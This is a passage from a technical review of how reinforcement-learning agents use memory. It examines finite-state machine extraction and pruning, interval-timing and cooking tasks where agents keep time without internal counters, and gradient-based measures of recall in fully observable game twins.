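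*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises a related objection to both papers. Minimisation changes the agent, yet researchers treat the result as equivalent to the original. The agent acts like the extracted machine, but "it is not internally behaving this way". The objection is stronger for functional pruning, which deliberately changes the policy's behaviour.

Machado and colleagues show how much a policy can gain from determinism alone. They tested the Brute, an algorithm that remembers the action sequences it has tried and replays the best one. They introduced "sticky actions", which make the game repeat the player's previous action with 25% probability at each step. In Space Invaders, the Brute's average score fell from 1,432 to 148, while DQN's went from 673 to 687. In Asterix, the Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

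Sticky actions would be a useful test for the Pong networks, but they might not settle the question. An open-loop policy would lose its place after an unexpected repeat, but a reactive policy that had only memorised frames from one game could also fail, because it would soon meet unfamiliar frames. A more direct test would be to freeze the image halfway through a game and see whether the network continues its usual moves, or to clear its hidden state and see whether it recovers from the next frame. Neither paper reports such a test.

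### What pruning tests

Functional pruning tests whether a policy needs its observations to get its score, not whether it uses them. The Pong policy responded to the ball's starting position, and pruning showed only that it could have got its score without that information.

Even this result is partly guaranteed in a deterministic game, because an open-loop policy that replays the actions of any successful policy gets the same score. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that such policies must exist, but point out that networks don't have to learn them, and that theirs mostly did not.

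Pruning is more informative when the machine often returns to the same states. In Pong, the machine comes back to its decision point in every round, so pruning showed that one loop was enough to win every time. In Ms. Pac-Man, the machine took most branches only once and no transition more than four times per game. That machine is close to a recording, so it is less surprising that pruning could remove the branches.

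The exactly equal scores are another reason for caution. In a game such as Space Invaders, changing a single move can alter the rest of the game, yet one machine scored 1,820 both before and after losing all 102 of its decision points. Many of the branches may have led to the same actions anyway, a possibility the researchers mention. If so, those decision points were differences in the codes rather than in the policy's behaviour.

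A branch that survives pruning may not be essential either. Pruning removes one branch at a time and always redirects the machine to the most frequent alternative. A surviving branch might have been removable if the machine had been redirected to a different alternative, or if another branch had been removed with it.

The Mode Counter Environment could also be used to test pruning, although Danesh and colleagues don't report using it. After pruning, Blind should have no decision points. In the smallest machines for Amnesia and Tracker, all four decision points should remain with all their branches, because sending the machine to the wrong mode immediately causes a mistake. An unminimised Tracker machine, which can have dozens of states, would be a harder test, because pruning would have to remove the branches that reflect only noise and keep the ones that reveal the next mode.

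### Control tasks with random starts

The three control tasks vary from episode to episode, so a recording of one successful episode is of little use in the next. In CartPole, the agent starts from a random position and pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The pruned machine has one decision point for pushing left and another for pushing right. It switches from left to right once the pole's velocity passes a threshold, and switches back depending on both the pole's velocity and its angle. This strategy is sensible, and it earned the maximum score of 500.

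In Acrobot, the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum up to a certain height by applying force at the middle joint. Here too, the pruned machine has two main states. It pushes one way until the lower part can't rise any further, then pushes the other way, building momentum with each swing.

In Lunar Lander, where the agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft, 184 and 230 decision points remained. The researchers concluded that observations play a strong strategic role in the game. At most of the decision points they examined, height above the ground mattered most. The first decision point depended mainly on the craft's horizontal and vertical speed, which determined the thruster to fire. The researchers couldn't briefly describe the whole machine.

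These tasks are a useful check on the Atari results because they show that pruning doesn't always remove every decision point. They also show that minimisation can lower scores. It made no difference to scores in the Atari games, but in Lunar Lander one machine's score fell from 180 to 165 and the other's from 205 to 147. This is probably because new episodes reached combinations missing from the records, where minimisation had filled the gaps badly.

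### When every episode is different

In Atari games with added randomness, the approach of Danesh and colleagues often produced machines that they couldn't analyse, in which most states appeared in only one episode. The researchers offer two explanations. The method may be inadequate, for example because the bottlenecks give different codes to situations that the network treats alike. Or the machines may accurately describe a network that has stored many fixed action patterns and follows whichever one best fits a new observation. In that case, the remedy would be to train the policies differently.

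Randomness alone doesn't prevent extraction. Tracker is also random, and extraction produced correct machines there in three of four runs. But Tracker has only ten situations to tell apart, and every episode returns to them constantly.

Lu and Liu (2019), in *A²*, had already run into the same problem with a simulated underwater platform that had to hold its position against currents up to 50% stronger than its thrusters. The currents differed in every episode. To limit the errors that build up when a network reuses its own codes, they trained the hidden-state bottleneck to reconstruct its input accurately after two passes as well as one. Even so, 400 episodes produced 16,931 hidden-state codes and 15,619 observation codes. Minimisation reduced these to 114 states and 2,047 symbols, which they considered nearly impossible to interpret.

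They then looked at 20 episodes and kept only the states that appeared in at least 17 of them. This left the initial state and five states in which the thrusters were at full power. In 14 of the 20 episodes, the platform settled into a cycle among these states, in time with the current. The cycle is a plausible summary of what the policy does, but it leaves out most of the machine. Unlike a pruned Atari machine, the six states cannot be run as a controller to check whether they are enough.

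More recent methods extract controllers that work in large random environments. Hudák and colleagues argue that bottlenecks with many three-valued units make the number of memory states explode. Instead, they train a network that imitates the policy and selects directly from a fixed number of memory states. On seven tasks with up to 520,000 environment states, controllers with three memory states performed almost as well as the original networks. In a network traffic management task, the original scored −12.56 and the controller −12.71. In a drone task, the chance of success was 61% with the original and 58% with the controller.

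The researchers set the number of memory states to three in advance, so it doesn't measure how much memory the policy used. The result shows that a little memory is enough for a good score, much as pruning did for Atari.

Hudák and colleagues also tested harder tasks, in which one controller had to cope with thousands of variants of the same environment. In one of these tasks, the gap between the policy and the extracted controller widened as the policy improved. The gap disappeared when they let the imitating network keep continuous memory instead of a few discrete states, so it came from the limit on memory rather than from poor imitation. The same comparison in random Atari games could show whether a small machine fails there because the extraction is poor or because the policy uses more memory than the machine allows.

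*Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* compares bottlenecks with k-means++, a standard clustering algorithm that offers a simpler way to group hidden states. Clustering gave the best results overall. Training the bottleneck together with the policy was less stable than adding it afterwards. The paper describes the best way to extract finite-state machines from recurrent networks as an open problem.

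Its method also avoids gaps in the table. It feeds every possible observation to the network from every memory state and records the result, rather than recording only the combinations that occur in play. Hudák and colleagues fill in their tables the same way. An Atari game has far too many possible frames for this, but one could try every recorded symbol in every recorded state. For Pong that would take about 142,000 single steps of the network with bottlenecks, which is a small computation. Many of these combinations would be new to the network, so its responses might make little sense as play, but they would still show whether its next state depends on the frame, the hidden state or both.

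## Can an agent pass a counting or timing test without an internal counter?

An agent can pass without an internal counter if its actions change what it observes next. It can then keep time without memory by moving in a fixed way and reading the elapsed time off its position. Some timing tasks are easier still, because the agent can repeat the same action at every step until it works. In either case, a high score doesn't show that the network contains a counter, and an interpretability method that finds no memory may be right.

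### Keeping time with eye movements

Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, adapted a task that neuroscientists use with people and monkeys. The agent looks at a simulated screen, and each of its actions is a small eye movement. A trial goes like this:

1. The agent looks at a cross in the centre, and a target appears elsewhere on the screen.
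2. After a short delay, a red "Ready" cue flashes.
3. Some time later, a yellow "Set" cue flashes. The time between the two flashes is the sample interval, which is a random multiple of ten between 10 and 100 frames.
4. The agent has to let the same amount of time pass again and then look at the target.

The agent earned a reward if its wait was close enough to the sample interval. The tolerance started at 20 frames and narrowed as the agent succeeded. Nothing on the screen showed how long ago a cue had flashed, so the task seems to require a memory of elapsed time.

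The researchers compared two agents that differed in one layer of 128 units. The recurrent agent used an LSTM for this layer, while the feedforward agent used ordinary units, which carry nothing over from one frame to the next.

The recurrent agent became almost perfect and also reproduced intervals that were not in its training. The feedforward agent learned the task too, though more slowly and less accurately. Its waits varied more, and it tended to wait too long after the shortest intervals and too briefly after the longest. Even so, its average waits were close to the sample intervals.

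Recordings of the agents' gaze show how this was possible. The recurrent agent kept looking at roughly the same spot while it measured the sample interval. The feedforward agent began moving its gaze along a fixed path as soon as "Ready" flashed. When "Set" flashed, it left this path and followed another to the target. The longer the sample interval, the further it had moved along the first path and the longer it then took to reach the target. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", after stigmergy, the biological term for animals coordinating through traces they leave in their surroundings. They compare it to rats that learned to time an interval by filling it with a fixed routine of movements.

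A simplified version shows why such a policy needs no memory. Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a corridor with two lanes. It observes which square it is on and whether a light is flashing, and it follows three rules:

- In the upper lane, move one square to the right.
- If the light flashes, change to the lower lane.
- In the lower lane, move one square to the left, or press a button if already at the end.

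If the light flashes after seven steps, the agent is seven squares from the end and needs seven steps to walk back. Apart from the time it takes to change lanes, it reproduces any interval that fits into the corridor. A reactive policy can do this because the agent's square serves as the count and its lane records whether the light has flashed.

The recurrent agent did something similar inside its network. Deverett and colleagues summarised the LSTM's activity by its first principal component, the direction along which it varied most. This value rose steadily from "Ready" to "Set", then fell back to its initial level over an equal interval. The agent's position in the corridor rose and fell in the same way.

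The feedforward agent's hidden units also varied with the interval, even though they can't store anything. They must have reflected the current view, which depended on where the agent was looking. So finding elapsed time in a network's activity doesn't prove that the network stores it.

The interval task requires keeping track of time, but either the network or the environment can do it. If a designer listed "internal memory" as the known answer, a method that correctly described the feedforward policy as reactive would fail the test.

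The recurrent agent may also have used its surroundings. After "Set", it moved its gaze steadily towards the target to arrive on time, so its gaze position also indicated how much time was left. A researcher could distinguish this from internal timing by shifting the gaze partway through the wait without changing the hidden state. An agent that relied on an internal timer would still try to arrive on time, while one that relied on gaze position would arrive early or late. Deverett and colleagues don't report this test.

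### Memory that the agent writes down

Some researchers give agents an external memory on purpose. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' approach, the agent chooses two actions at each step, one that affects the environment and one that changes a small external memory. The next observation includes the contents of this memory, so a reactive policy can use them. The idea goes back to Michael Littman in 1993. Peshkin and others first tested it in 1999, with some success on small tasks that needed only one bit of memory.

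An agent with an external memory can count without an internal counter. In the task where the observation never changes and the agent must perform three actions in the right order, suppose the memory holds the last action the agent chose to save. A reactive policy can then perform and save action 1 when the memory is empty, perform and save action 2 when the memory contains 1, and perform action 3 when the memory contains 2.

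Such a policy can be hard to learn because different histories can leave the agent with the same memory. If the agent starts with action 2 and saves it, its memory looks just as it would halfway through a correct sequence, although it can no longer earn the reward. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates an action's value partly from the estimated value of the situation that follows. The correct first action is worth γ², because the reward comes two steps later, but the wrong one gets an estimate of γ, because it seems to skip a step. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiment, Q-learning kept switching between a perfect policy and one that earned nothing.

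The researchers had more success with algorithms that look further ahead and with memories that can hold only actual observations. In two navigation tasks called Hallway, agents with such a memory found good solutions, while LSTM agents did no better than chance. External memory is also easier to interpret because every write is an action and all the contents are visible. A researcher can log what the agent stored without decoding a hidden state, and can overwrite it to test whether the agent uses it.

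Agents can also benefit from traces that nobody designed as a memory. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation occurred earlier. For example, a reader who finds a page corner folded knows that they have seen it unfolded. The paper proves that if a history contains an artifact, one can drop at least one observation from that history without losing any information about the next observation.

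The researchers had agents without memory search a 13 × 13 grid for a goal, and measured how many adjustable weights an agent needed to do well with and without a visible path. With the shortest path in view, an agent with 16 weights per action did better than one with 64 weights and no path. In another version, the agent's own movements left a trail that gradually faded. The trail tended to help agents of all sizes, and the benefit was statistically significant for those with 256 weights per action. The reward did not encourage the agents to leave or follow a trail.

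Martin and colleagues describe the savings in weights as externalised memory, but the number of weights measures how much an agent can learn during training, not how much it can recall within an episode. A path drawn by the designer is also more like a signpost than a record of the agent's past, and geometric landmarks helped some agents too. Only the fading trail shows an agent benefiting from traces of its own behaviour.

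### An oven that the agent can keep checking

An agent can also do without a counter by repeating an action until it works. *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of cooking tasks for studying how agents keep time. On a small grid, the agent fetches an onion, puts it in an oven and collects the soup when it is ready. In the basic task, the cooking time is always the same, and nothing shows when it is over. Trying to take the soup out too early has no effect. The agent earns a reward of 1 for delivering the soup and nothing for good timing, although discounting makes an earlier delivery worth more.

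The best policy doesn't need to estimate time. An agent that tries the oven at every step gets the soup as soon as possible, so it does as well as one that waits for exactly the right time.

To tell these policies apart, the researchers recorded the "first oven check", the time on the oven's hidden timer when the agent starts the unbroken series of attempts that ends with it taking the soup. An agent that checks constantly scores 0, and one that times the soup perfectly scores the full cooking time.

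They tested a network without memory, called the CNN, and two kinds of recurrent network with 8, 125 or 256 memory units. One was an LSTM and the other a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), which resembles biological neurons more closely. The table shows the average first check for each cooking time, with a dash where no run learned to deliver the soup:

| Network | 4 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps | 12 steps | 18 steps | 24 steps |
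|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| LSTM, 8 units | 3.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 12.5 | – | 10.8 |
| LSTM, 125 units | 4.0 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 22.8 |
| LSTM, 256 units | 4.0 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 17.1 | 23.7 |
| CTRNN, 8 units | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 | – |
| CTRNN, 125 units | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| CTRNN, 256 units | 2.0 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 12.5 | 16.9 |

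The CNN started checking almost at once and still delivered the soup. The larger LSTMs waited until about the right moment, although they gained nothing from it. Pednekar and colleagues say that the CNN relied on "embodied" timing, meaning a fixed sequence of movements that fills the interval. But its first checks were very close to 0, which suggests that it didn't time the soup at all.

A late first check doesn't prove that an agent has an internal timer, because the agent could have been pacing up and down. The researchers therefore also counted how many different action sequences each agent used while the soup was cooking. They took a single sequence as a sign of embodied timing and a large number as a sign of an internal sense of time. Neither inference is reliable, because an agent with an internal counter may produce a single sequence by standing still while it counts, and an agent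 without memory may produce many by following different paths from different squares.

The size of the grid provides a stronger argument. The grid has at most 15 squares, and while the soup cooks, the agent's position is the only part of its observation that changes. A reactive policy that always takes the same action for the same observation must therefore start repeating itself within 15 steps. If it hasn't checked the oven by then, it never will. A reactive policy that pauses at random could stretch its walk to 24 steps, but its waits would then have a standard deviation of at least 3.7 steps. The timing of the 256-unit LSTM's first checks had a standard deviation of only 2.1 steps, so the LSTM must have been using its hidden state.

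Another Chronocooked task, temporal bisection, does reward knowledge of time. The oven runs for either a short or a long time and then signals that the soup is ready. The agent has to take the soup to one counter if the time was short and to another if it was long. Checking the oven repeatedly doesn't help. All the CNN's runs learned to deliver soup, but only 8.3% learned to choose the counter by cooking time. Among runs that learned to deliver soup, 100% of the 125-unit LSTM's and 94% of the 256-unit CTRNN's learned to choose the counter this way.

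Pednekar and colleagues link the CNN's few successes to temporal-difference learning, which passes credit for a reward back to earlier steps. This may explain how the agent learned, but not how the trained network could tell a short time from a long one. The network had no memory and only its current observation to go on, so the information was probably in the agent's position when the oven gave its signal. An agent that walks away from the oven gets further the longer the soup cooks.

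### What a timer looks like inside a network

Two earlier studies from the group behind Chronocooked examined their networks' internal activity, which the Chronocooked study did not. In one of them, *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), an agent watched a video and had to mark every fourth frame, or every second, third or fifth in other versions. It gained 1 point for each correct mark and lost 1 for each wrong or missed mark. In the four-frame version, the strongest pattern in the LSTM's activity repeated every four frames and accounted for 56% of the variation. Units that strongly influenced the decision to mark a frame had especially large oscillations. In a variant where the task began only after a red frame, large oscillations at the right frequency appeared only after that frame.

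The other study, *Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Khaluf and colleagues, 2025), used an early version of the soup task, with cooking times of 7 to 10 steps. Some agents also had to compare numbers while the soup was cooking, and they made their first oven check later, much as people produce longer intervals when distracted. The LSTM's activity had complex oscillations that restarted with each new soup, but the researchers found no clear evidence of a timer.

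| Study | What the agent has to do | Reward for timing | Main pattern in the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deverett and colleagues | measure a varying interval and reproduce it once | at the end of each trial | a rise followed by a fall |
| Pednekar and colleagues, video task | mark the same interval over and over | at each mark | oscillation with the same period as the interval |
| Pednekar and colleagues, soup task | collect soup that cooks for a fixed time | only indirectly, through faster deliveries | complex oscillations, no clear timer |

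The tasks can explain much of this. If a policy chooses its actions from its hidden state and marks every fourth frame, whatever the video shows, something in that state must repeat every four frames. The oscillation follows from the behaviour, so finding it reveals little about how the network produces that behaviour. By the same reasoning, any network that plays Blind with lifespans of 1, 2, 3 and 4 should have a ten-step rhythm.

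The rise and fall in the interval task is more informative, because the network could have solved the task differently, for instance with an unrelated pattern of activity for each of the ten intervals. In the soup task, an agent can do well without timing anything. Pednekar and colleagues suggest that they found no timer there because timing was only part of a larger job and earned no immediate reward. Their method may also have missed a timer, because they looked at the strongest patterns in the network's activity, and a timer could be among the weaker ones in an agent that walks around carrying things.

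Another possible explanation concerns which part of the network researchers examine. Agents of this kind usually compute two outputs, an action and an estimate of future reward called the value. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, gave some of their agents a separate recurrent network for each output. Units whose activity rose or fell steadily were common in the value network but almost absent from the action network, where activity oscillated instead.

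This makes sense because a value estimate has to change as a reward approaches. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.37 when it is 100 steps away and 0.90 when it is 10 steps away. In Deverett and colleagues' agent, one LSTM was used for both actions and value estimates, so the ramp may have partly served to estimate value. In the video task, actions and value estimates had separate networks, and Pednekar and colleagues analysed only the action network.

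The interval and video tasks therefore differ both in what the agent has to do and in which part of the network the researchers examined. Training agents with separate networks on the interval task would help separate these two explanations. If the ramp also appeared in the action network, the task would be the more likely cause.

Lin and colleagues also show that activity can look like a timer without being one. They trained agents on two tasks. One required timing: judging which of two stimuli lasted longer. The other didn't: remembering a stimulus during a delay and then choosing the other one. Both tasks produced "time cells", units whose activity depends reliably on elapsed time, and units whose activity rose or fell steadily, though the timing task produced more of the latter. Even in untrained networks, nearly all units met the usual criteria for time cells, although none rose or fell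 steadily. After disabling such units in trained networks, the researchers concluded that the units contributed to performance largely by keeping the network's overall activity going, whether or not the task involved timing.

### Closing the loopholes

A designer can prevent an agent from using its position as a clock by ensuring that its actions don't affect its observations, as in the Mode Counter Environment. The video task has the same property, and it provides the clearest evidence of an internal timer among these studies. When Pednekar and colleagues showed the trained agent a blank video, it still earned the maximum reward of 5. All the frames were identical, so the agent could only have tracked time in its hidden state.

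But uninformative observations can make learning harder. Agents trained on a blank video, a single repeated frame or random frames failed to learn the task with the same amount of training. The researchers conclude that the agent needs a coherent video to develop its timer, though longer training might also have helped. Koul and colleagues' networks did learn to play Blind from pure noise, but they had a perfect player to imitate at every step.

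The designer also has to check that the agent doesn't receive its own last action as an input. With that input, a policy without memory could play perfectly in a version of Blind where each mode lasts one step.

When a task requires the agent to be able to change its view, the designer can try to hide the traces. Martin and colleagues prove that every environment with artifacts has an "artifactless copy", which has the same observations, actions and rewards but enough added noise that nothing about the past can be inferred with certainty from any observation. If an agent without memory does well in the original and badly in the copy, it was probably relying on such traces. But hiding traces can also make the agent need to remember more. If the screen in the interval task went blank between cues, the agent could no longer use its view as a clock, but it would also have to remember where it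 was looking.

Repeated checking calls for a penalty. Suppose that soup takes T steps to cook, that each failed check costs c, and that each step of delay after the soup is ready costs d. An agent with a perfect timer loses nothing, while one that checks constantly loses cT. If an agent has no memory and no other clue to the time, it can do better by checking at random, with probability p at each step. Its expected loss is then

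c · T · p + d · (1/p − 1)

which is smallest when p = √(d / (cT)), as long as cT is greater than d. If T is 24 and both costs are 1, the agent should check on about one step in five and will lose 8.8 on average, compared with 24 for constant checking. Even a modest penalty therefore separates agents that can keep time from agents that can't.

Chronocooked has a stricter version in which the agent can take the soup out at any time but gets the full reward only if it does so within a certain window. This made training much harder. Few agents learned when the strict rule applied from the start, so the researchers began with a lenient version and tightened it later. When the agent had to hit the exact step, the LSTMs succeeded for at least one cooking time, but every CTRNN failed. The main text reports one successful CNN run on this task, but according to the appendix, the CNN never got past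 the lenient stage.

The more forgiving variant reopened the loophole that the penalty was meant to close. For the shortest cooking time, the window opened as soon as the soup went into the oven, so an agent could earn the full reward by taking the soup out immediately. The CNN succeeded when this was the only cooking time but failed when the researchers added a second one that required the agent to wait.

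Randomising the durations prevents an agent from succeeding with one fixed sequence of actions, but the agent could still use its position as a clock. Deverett and colleagues' feedforward agent coped with ten intervals in random order. Randomisation also changes the task, because the agent must find out which duration applies. It may have to measure the interval first or learn what signals mean, so a failure doesn't clearly indicate poor timing. It is also useful to test agents on durations they never met in training. The feedforward agent did worse on these than the recurrent one, which suggests that its paths suited the intervals it had practised.

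A memoryless agent is a good control because it can reveal loopholes that the designer didn't think of. The designer trains the same network without its recurrent part, and if this agent passes, the test doesn't require internal memory. The feedforward agent passed the interval task this way, and the CNN passed the basic soup task. This control requires an extra round of training, preferably with many repeats, because the agent may find a loophole in only a few runs.

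A loophole may still exist even if the control fails. Deverett and colleagues' feedforward agent did much worse when the learning algorithm worked with stretches of 10 steps instead of 100, although the recurrent agent did not. A designer who had tried only the shorter stretches might have concluded that the task required internal memory. When the rules are simple enough, it is safer to calculate the best score an agent could get without memory. The 55% limit for Tracker applies to every reactive policy, including any that training would fail to find.

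## Do policies use memory that their task does not require?

Old observations often affect trained networks even when the current observation contains everything the agent needs. The clearest evidence comes from pairs of games that differ only in what the screen shows. However, much of this evidence concerns the network's estimates of future reward, which an old observation can change without changing any action.

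### Showing that a task requires memory

Before researchers can recognise unnecessary memory, they need to know whether the task requires any. They commonly test this by comparing agents that receive different amounts of information. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, which presents the POBAX benchmark, illustrates this with Battleship, where a player fires at a grid to sink hidden ships. In the hardest version, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. In the "perfect memory" version, it sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses. In the easiest version, the grid also shows the ships.

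A gap between the first two versions is evidence that memory helps. A gap between the first and the last is weaker evidence, because remembering earlier shots can't fully reveal where the ships are. The problem is clearer in a variant of Blind with a random order of modes. With lifespans of 1, 2, 3 and 4, an agent that could see the mode would always be right and an agent without memory would be right on 40% of steps, but memory would hardly help because every observation is noise.

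The gap can also reverse for reasons unrelated to memory. POBAX tested simulated robots with some of their measurements hidden. In most of these tasks, recurrent agents with partial information outperformed memoryless agents that received the full state. Network width and the number of task copies run in parallel also affected the scores. The benchmark therefore recommends fixed settings for each task. With these settings, three memory-based algorithms all scored better than agents that had only the current observation and worse than agents with more information.

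### Holding a cue or updating a memory

Some tasks only require an agent to remember one early cue. In the memory-length experiment of *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent has to remember a single bit for up to 100 steps. Once the network has stored the bit, it only needs to keep that bit unchanged.

*Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2022) introduced Mortar Mayhem, a game that requires an agent to keep updating its memory. The agent watches a series of ten commands, each telling it to move to a neighbouring tile or stay put, and then carries them out in order. The researchers also tested the second half alone, with all ten commands on screen throughout. The agent no longer had to remember the commands, but it still needed a recurrent layer to keep track of how many it had carried out.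 On new levels, agents without recurrence never averaged a reward above 0.1, the reward for one command.

*Memory Gym* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2023) includes a game in which an agent must remember and carry out ten commands. It also has an endless version, which shows one new command each round and then requires the agent to carry out the whole list from the beginning. The average for GRU agents ranged from 4.2 to 6.2 commands in the ten-command game and from 84 to 120 in the endless one. The researchers suggest that the endless game is easier to learn because it starts with a single command and adds more as the agent succeeds. A low score on a memory task is therefore weak evidence that a network can't store enough information to do it.

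*Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations* (2024) describes how an expert could write down the memory that such games require. The expert lists pairs (p, q), meaning that the agent needs the observation from step p at step q. In Mortar Mayhem, p is the step at which a command appears and q is the step at which the agent carries it out. In Searing Spotlights, where the agent must cross a room after the lights fade, the expert pairs every earlier step with the current one, because the agent must work out its position from its starting point and all its moves.

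These pairs could serve as a known answer for testing methods that score past observations, but they would be incomplete in Mortar Mayhem, where the agent must also track which command comes next.

### Twins that differ only in what they show

To find memory use that a task doesn't require, researchers need a task where the current observation is enough. Wang and colleagues provide such tasks in POPGym Arcade, their collection of fully observable games and partially observable twins. The 2025 version had seven base games in 84 configurations, and the 2026 version has ten in 120. The twins have the same rules, rewards, actions and image format, and differ only in what the image shows:

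| Game | Fully observable twin | Partially observable twin |
|---|---|---|
| Battleship | marks all earlier hits and misses | marks only the cell under the cursor |
| CartPole | shows the cart, the pole and arrows for their speeds | shows only the arrows after the first step |
| Breakout | gives the ball a tail that shows its velocity | removes the tail and hides the ball on its way down |
| Navigator | shows the treasure and the explosives | shows them only at the first step |
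| Count Recall | displays all earlier cards | displays only the current cards |

Here, "fully observable" means that earlier images add no useful information to the current one. The Battleship twin doesn't show the ships, so it corresponds to POBAX's "perfect memory" version.

The researchers trained a network without memory and seven kinds with memory. The table below gives average returns for three of them, with the fully observable twin first. A Gated Delta Network is a recurrent architecture that stores its memory in a matrix.

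| Game and difficulty | No memory | Transformer | Gated Delta Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, hard | 0.95 / 0.31 | 0.92 / 0.71 | 0.91 / 0.87 |
| Count Recall, easy | 0.40 / 0.15 | 0.32 / 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.34 |
| Navigator, easy | 0.88 / −0.20 | 0.81 / 0.12 | 0.08 / −0.08 |
| Navigator, medium | 0.86 / −0.19 | −0.49 / −0.45 | −0.42 / −0.29 |
| Noisy CartPole, hard | 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.92 |

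Wang and colleagues summarise such results with two measures. Let J be the average return:

Observability Gap = J(with memory, fully observable) − J(with memory, partially observable)

Memory Bias = J(with memory, fully observable) − J(without memory, fully observable)

The Observability Gap measures how much worse an agent with memory performs when information is hidden. The Memory Bias measures how much adding memory helps or hurts when nothing is hidden.

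In hard CartPole, the Gated Delta Network has a gap of 0.04 and a bias of −0.04, so its memory makes up for nearly all the hidden information and barely hurts performance when nothing is hidden. In medium Navigator, its gap is low (−0.13) only because it failed at both twins. Its bias there is −1.28, because the network without memory did well when it could see everything.

Averaged over all the games, every memory model had a negative bias, so adding memory to a task that doesn't need it tended to make agents perform worse.

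Noisy CartPole is an exception, because both memory networks in the table did much better than the network without memory, even in the fully observable twin. The memory networks may have been easier to train. But if the noise obscures the true positions and speeds, combining several images would help, and the twin would not be fully observable. A researcher would need to rule out this second explanation before treating the game as a negative case.

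### How recall density works

Each memory network in these experiments had a bypass that carried the current image past the memory module, so a network could have learned to ignore its memory in the fully observable twins. Wang and colleagues tested whether it did by measuring how strongly each earlier image affected the network's output.

Let Q(n, a) be the network's estimate at step n of the future reward for action a. In a recurrent network, an earlier observation o(t) can affect this estimate only through the hidden states in between. By the chain rule of calculus, its effect is

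∂Q(n, a)/∂o(t) = ∂Q(n, a)/∂h(n) · ∂h(n)/∂h(n−1) · … · ∂h(t+1)/∂h(t) · ∂h(t)/∂o(t)

This gradient measures how much the estimate would change if a pixel in the old image changed slightly. If the network erases its memory at any step after t, one factor is zero, which makes the product zero.

The next step is to add up the sizes of the gradients over all pixels and actions:

g(t) = Σ_a ‖∂Q(n, a)/∂o(t)‖₁

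Dividing by the total for the episode turns this into a share:

δ(t) = g(t) / (g(0) + g(1) + … + g(n))

Episodes have different lengths, so the researchers describe each position as a fraction τ of the episode, with 0 at the beginning and 1 at the end. They then average the shares over m episodes, where episode j ends at step n_j:

recall density at τ = (1/m) · Σ_j δ_j(⌊τ · n_j⌋)

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole step. If a network used only the current image, its entire recall density would be at τ = 1.

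### Old images in games that don't need them

In every fully observable game and with every memory model, a substantial share of the recall density came from the first two-thirds of the episode. Wang and colleagues call this "value smearing". Maps of individual episodes showed that even images with no useful information, such as an empty board, had influence. The researchers also checked that training had stabilized in the games they examined most closely, so the effect was not just a sign of unfinished learning.

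Value smearing shows that old images can affect value estimates, but not that they affect actions. Suppose a network values two actions at 5 and 4 and chooses the better one. If an old image raises both values by 0.5, the network still chooses the same action. To address this, the researchers repeated most of their experiments with PPO, where they could take the gradient of the action probabilities instead. Action probabilities are closer to behaviour, although they can also change without affecting which action is most likely.

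Even accurate value estimates can show this smearing. If a policy's future actions depend on what it remembers, its future rewards will too, so an accurate estimate has to take the memory into account. The researchers also tried a discount factor of 0, which removes this complication because the value is then only the expected next reward.

Recall density consists of shares, so it does not show the absolute size of the effects. It would be the same if all the gradients were a thousand times smaller. Many small effects can also add up to a large share. For example, if g is 10 for the current image in an episode of 100 images and 0.1 for each of the others, the first 66 images account for 33% of the total (6.6 of 19.9), although each has only a hundredth of the current image's influence.

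Images make this worse because they contain so many numbers. Even the smaller images in POPGym Arcade have 128 × 128 pixels with three colour values each, or 49,152 numbers per image. Many tiny gradients can add up to a large total, and most of them describe single-pixel changes that would never happen in a game.

### Corrupting one old observation

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of old observations directly. They recorded episodes, added noise to a single image and recalculated the network's outputs at later steps. In the 2025 version of the paper, noise in one CartPole image changed the chosen action 50 steps later and the value estimates 100 steps later. The 2026 version reports that the action changed at both delays.

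An image full of noise might confuse the network's image-processing layers, so the researchers also shuffled the first few observations of an episode, which kept each image normal and changed only the order. This also disturbed later outputs in Battleship, Minesweeper and CartPole.

These tests avoid the main weaknesses of recall density because they measure changes in output, including changes of action. But the published examples cover only a few games and networks. They also use histories that would not occur in normal play, so they show that old observations can affect a policy's actions, not that they usually do. In a partially observable twin, even an ideal policy might respond to the noise, because an agent that has to work out the cart's position from its past speeds would misjudge it if one of those speeds were false.

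In ordinary play of Battleship, the same shots fired in two different orders can produce the same board and cursor position. In the fully observable twin, the order no longer matters, so if a policy chooses different actions after the two histories, it is using memory that it doesn't need. The histories should also end with the same action, because these networks receive their last action as an input.

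### Could this happen in Amnesia?

These results show why a network trained on Amnesia may use memory, even though the known answer is that the task needs none. In Amnesia, however, each step has only one correct action, so an old number can't change a perfect policy's choice. It could still affect the hidden state, or make the network slightly more or less confident in the correct action.

Recall density could therefore show that old observations influence an Amnesia network, even if the extracted machine shows no such influence. Both results could be right, since recall density measures small changes in the network's outputs and the extracted machine describes the network's choices. To show that the recall density result is wrong, a researcher would have to show that old observations don't affect the network's outputs at all.

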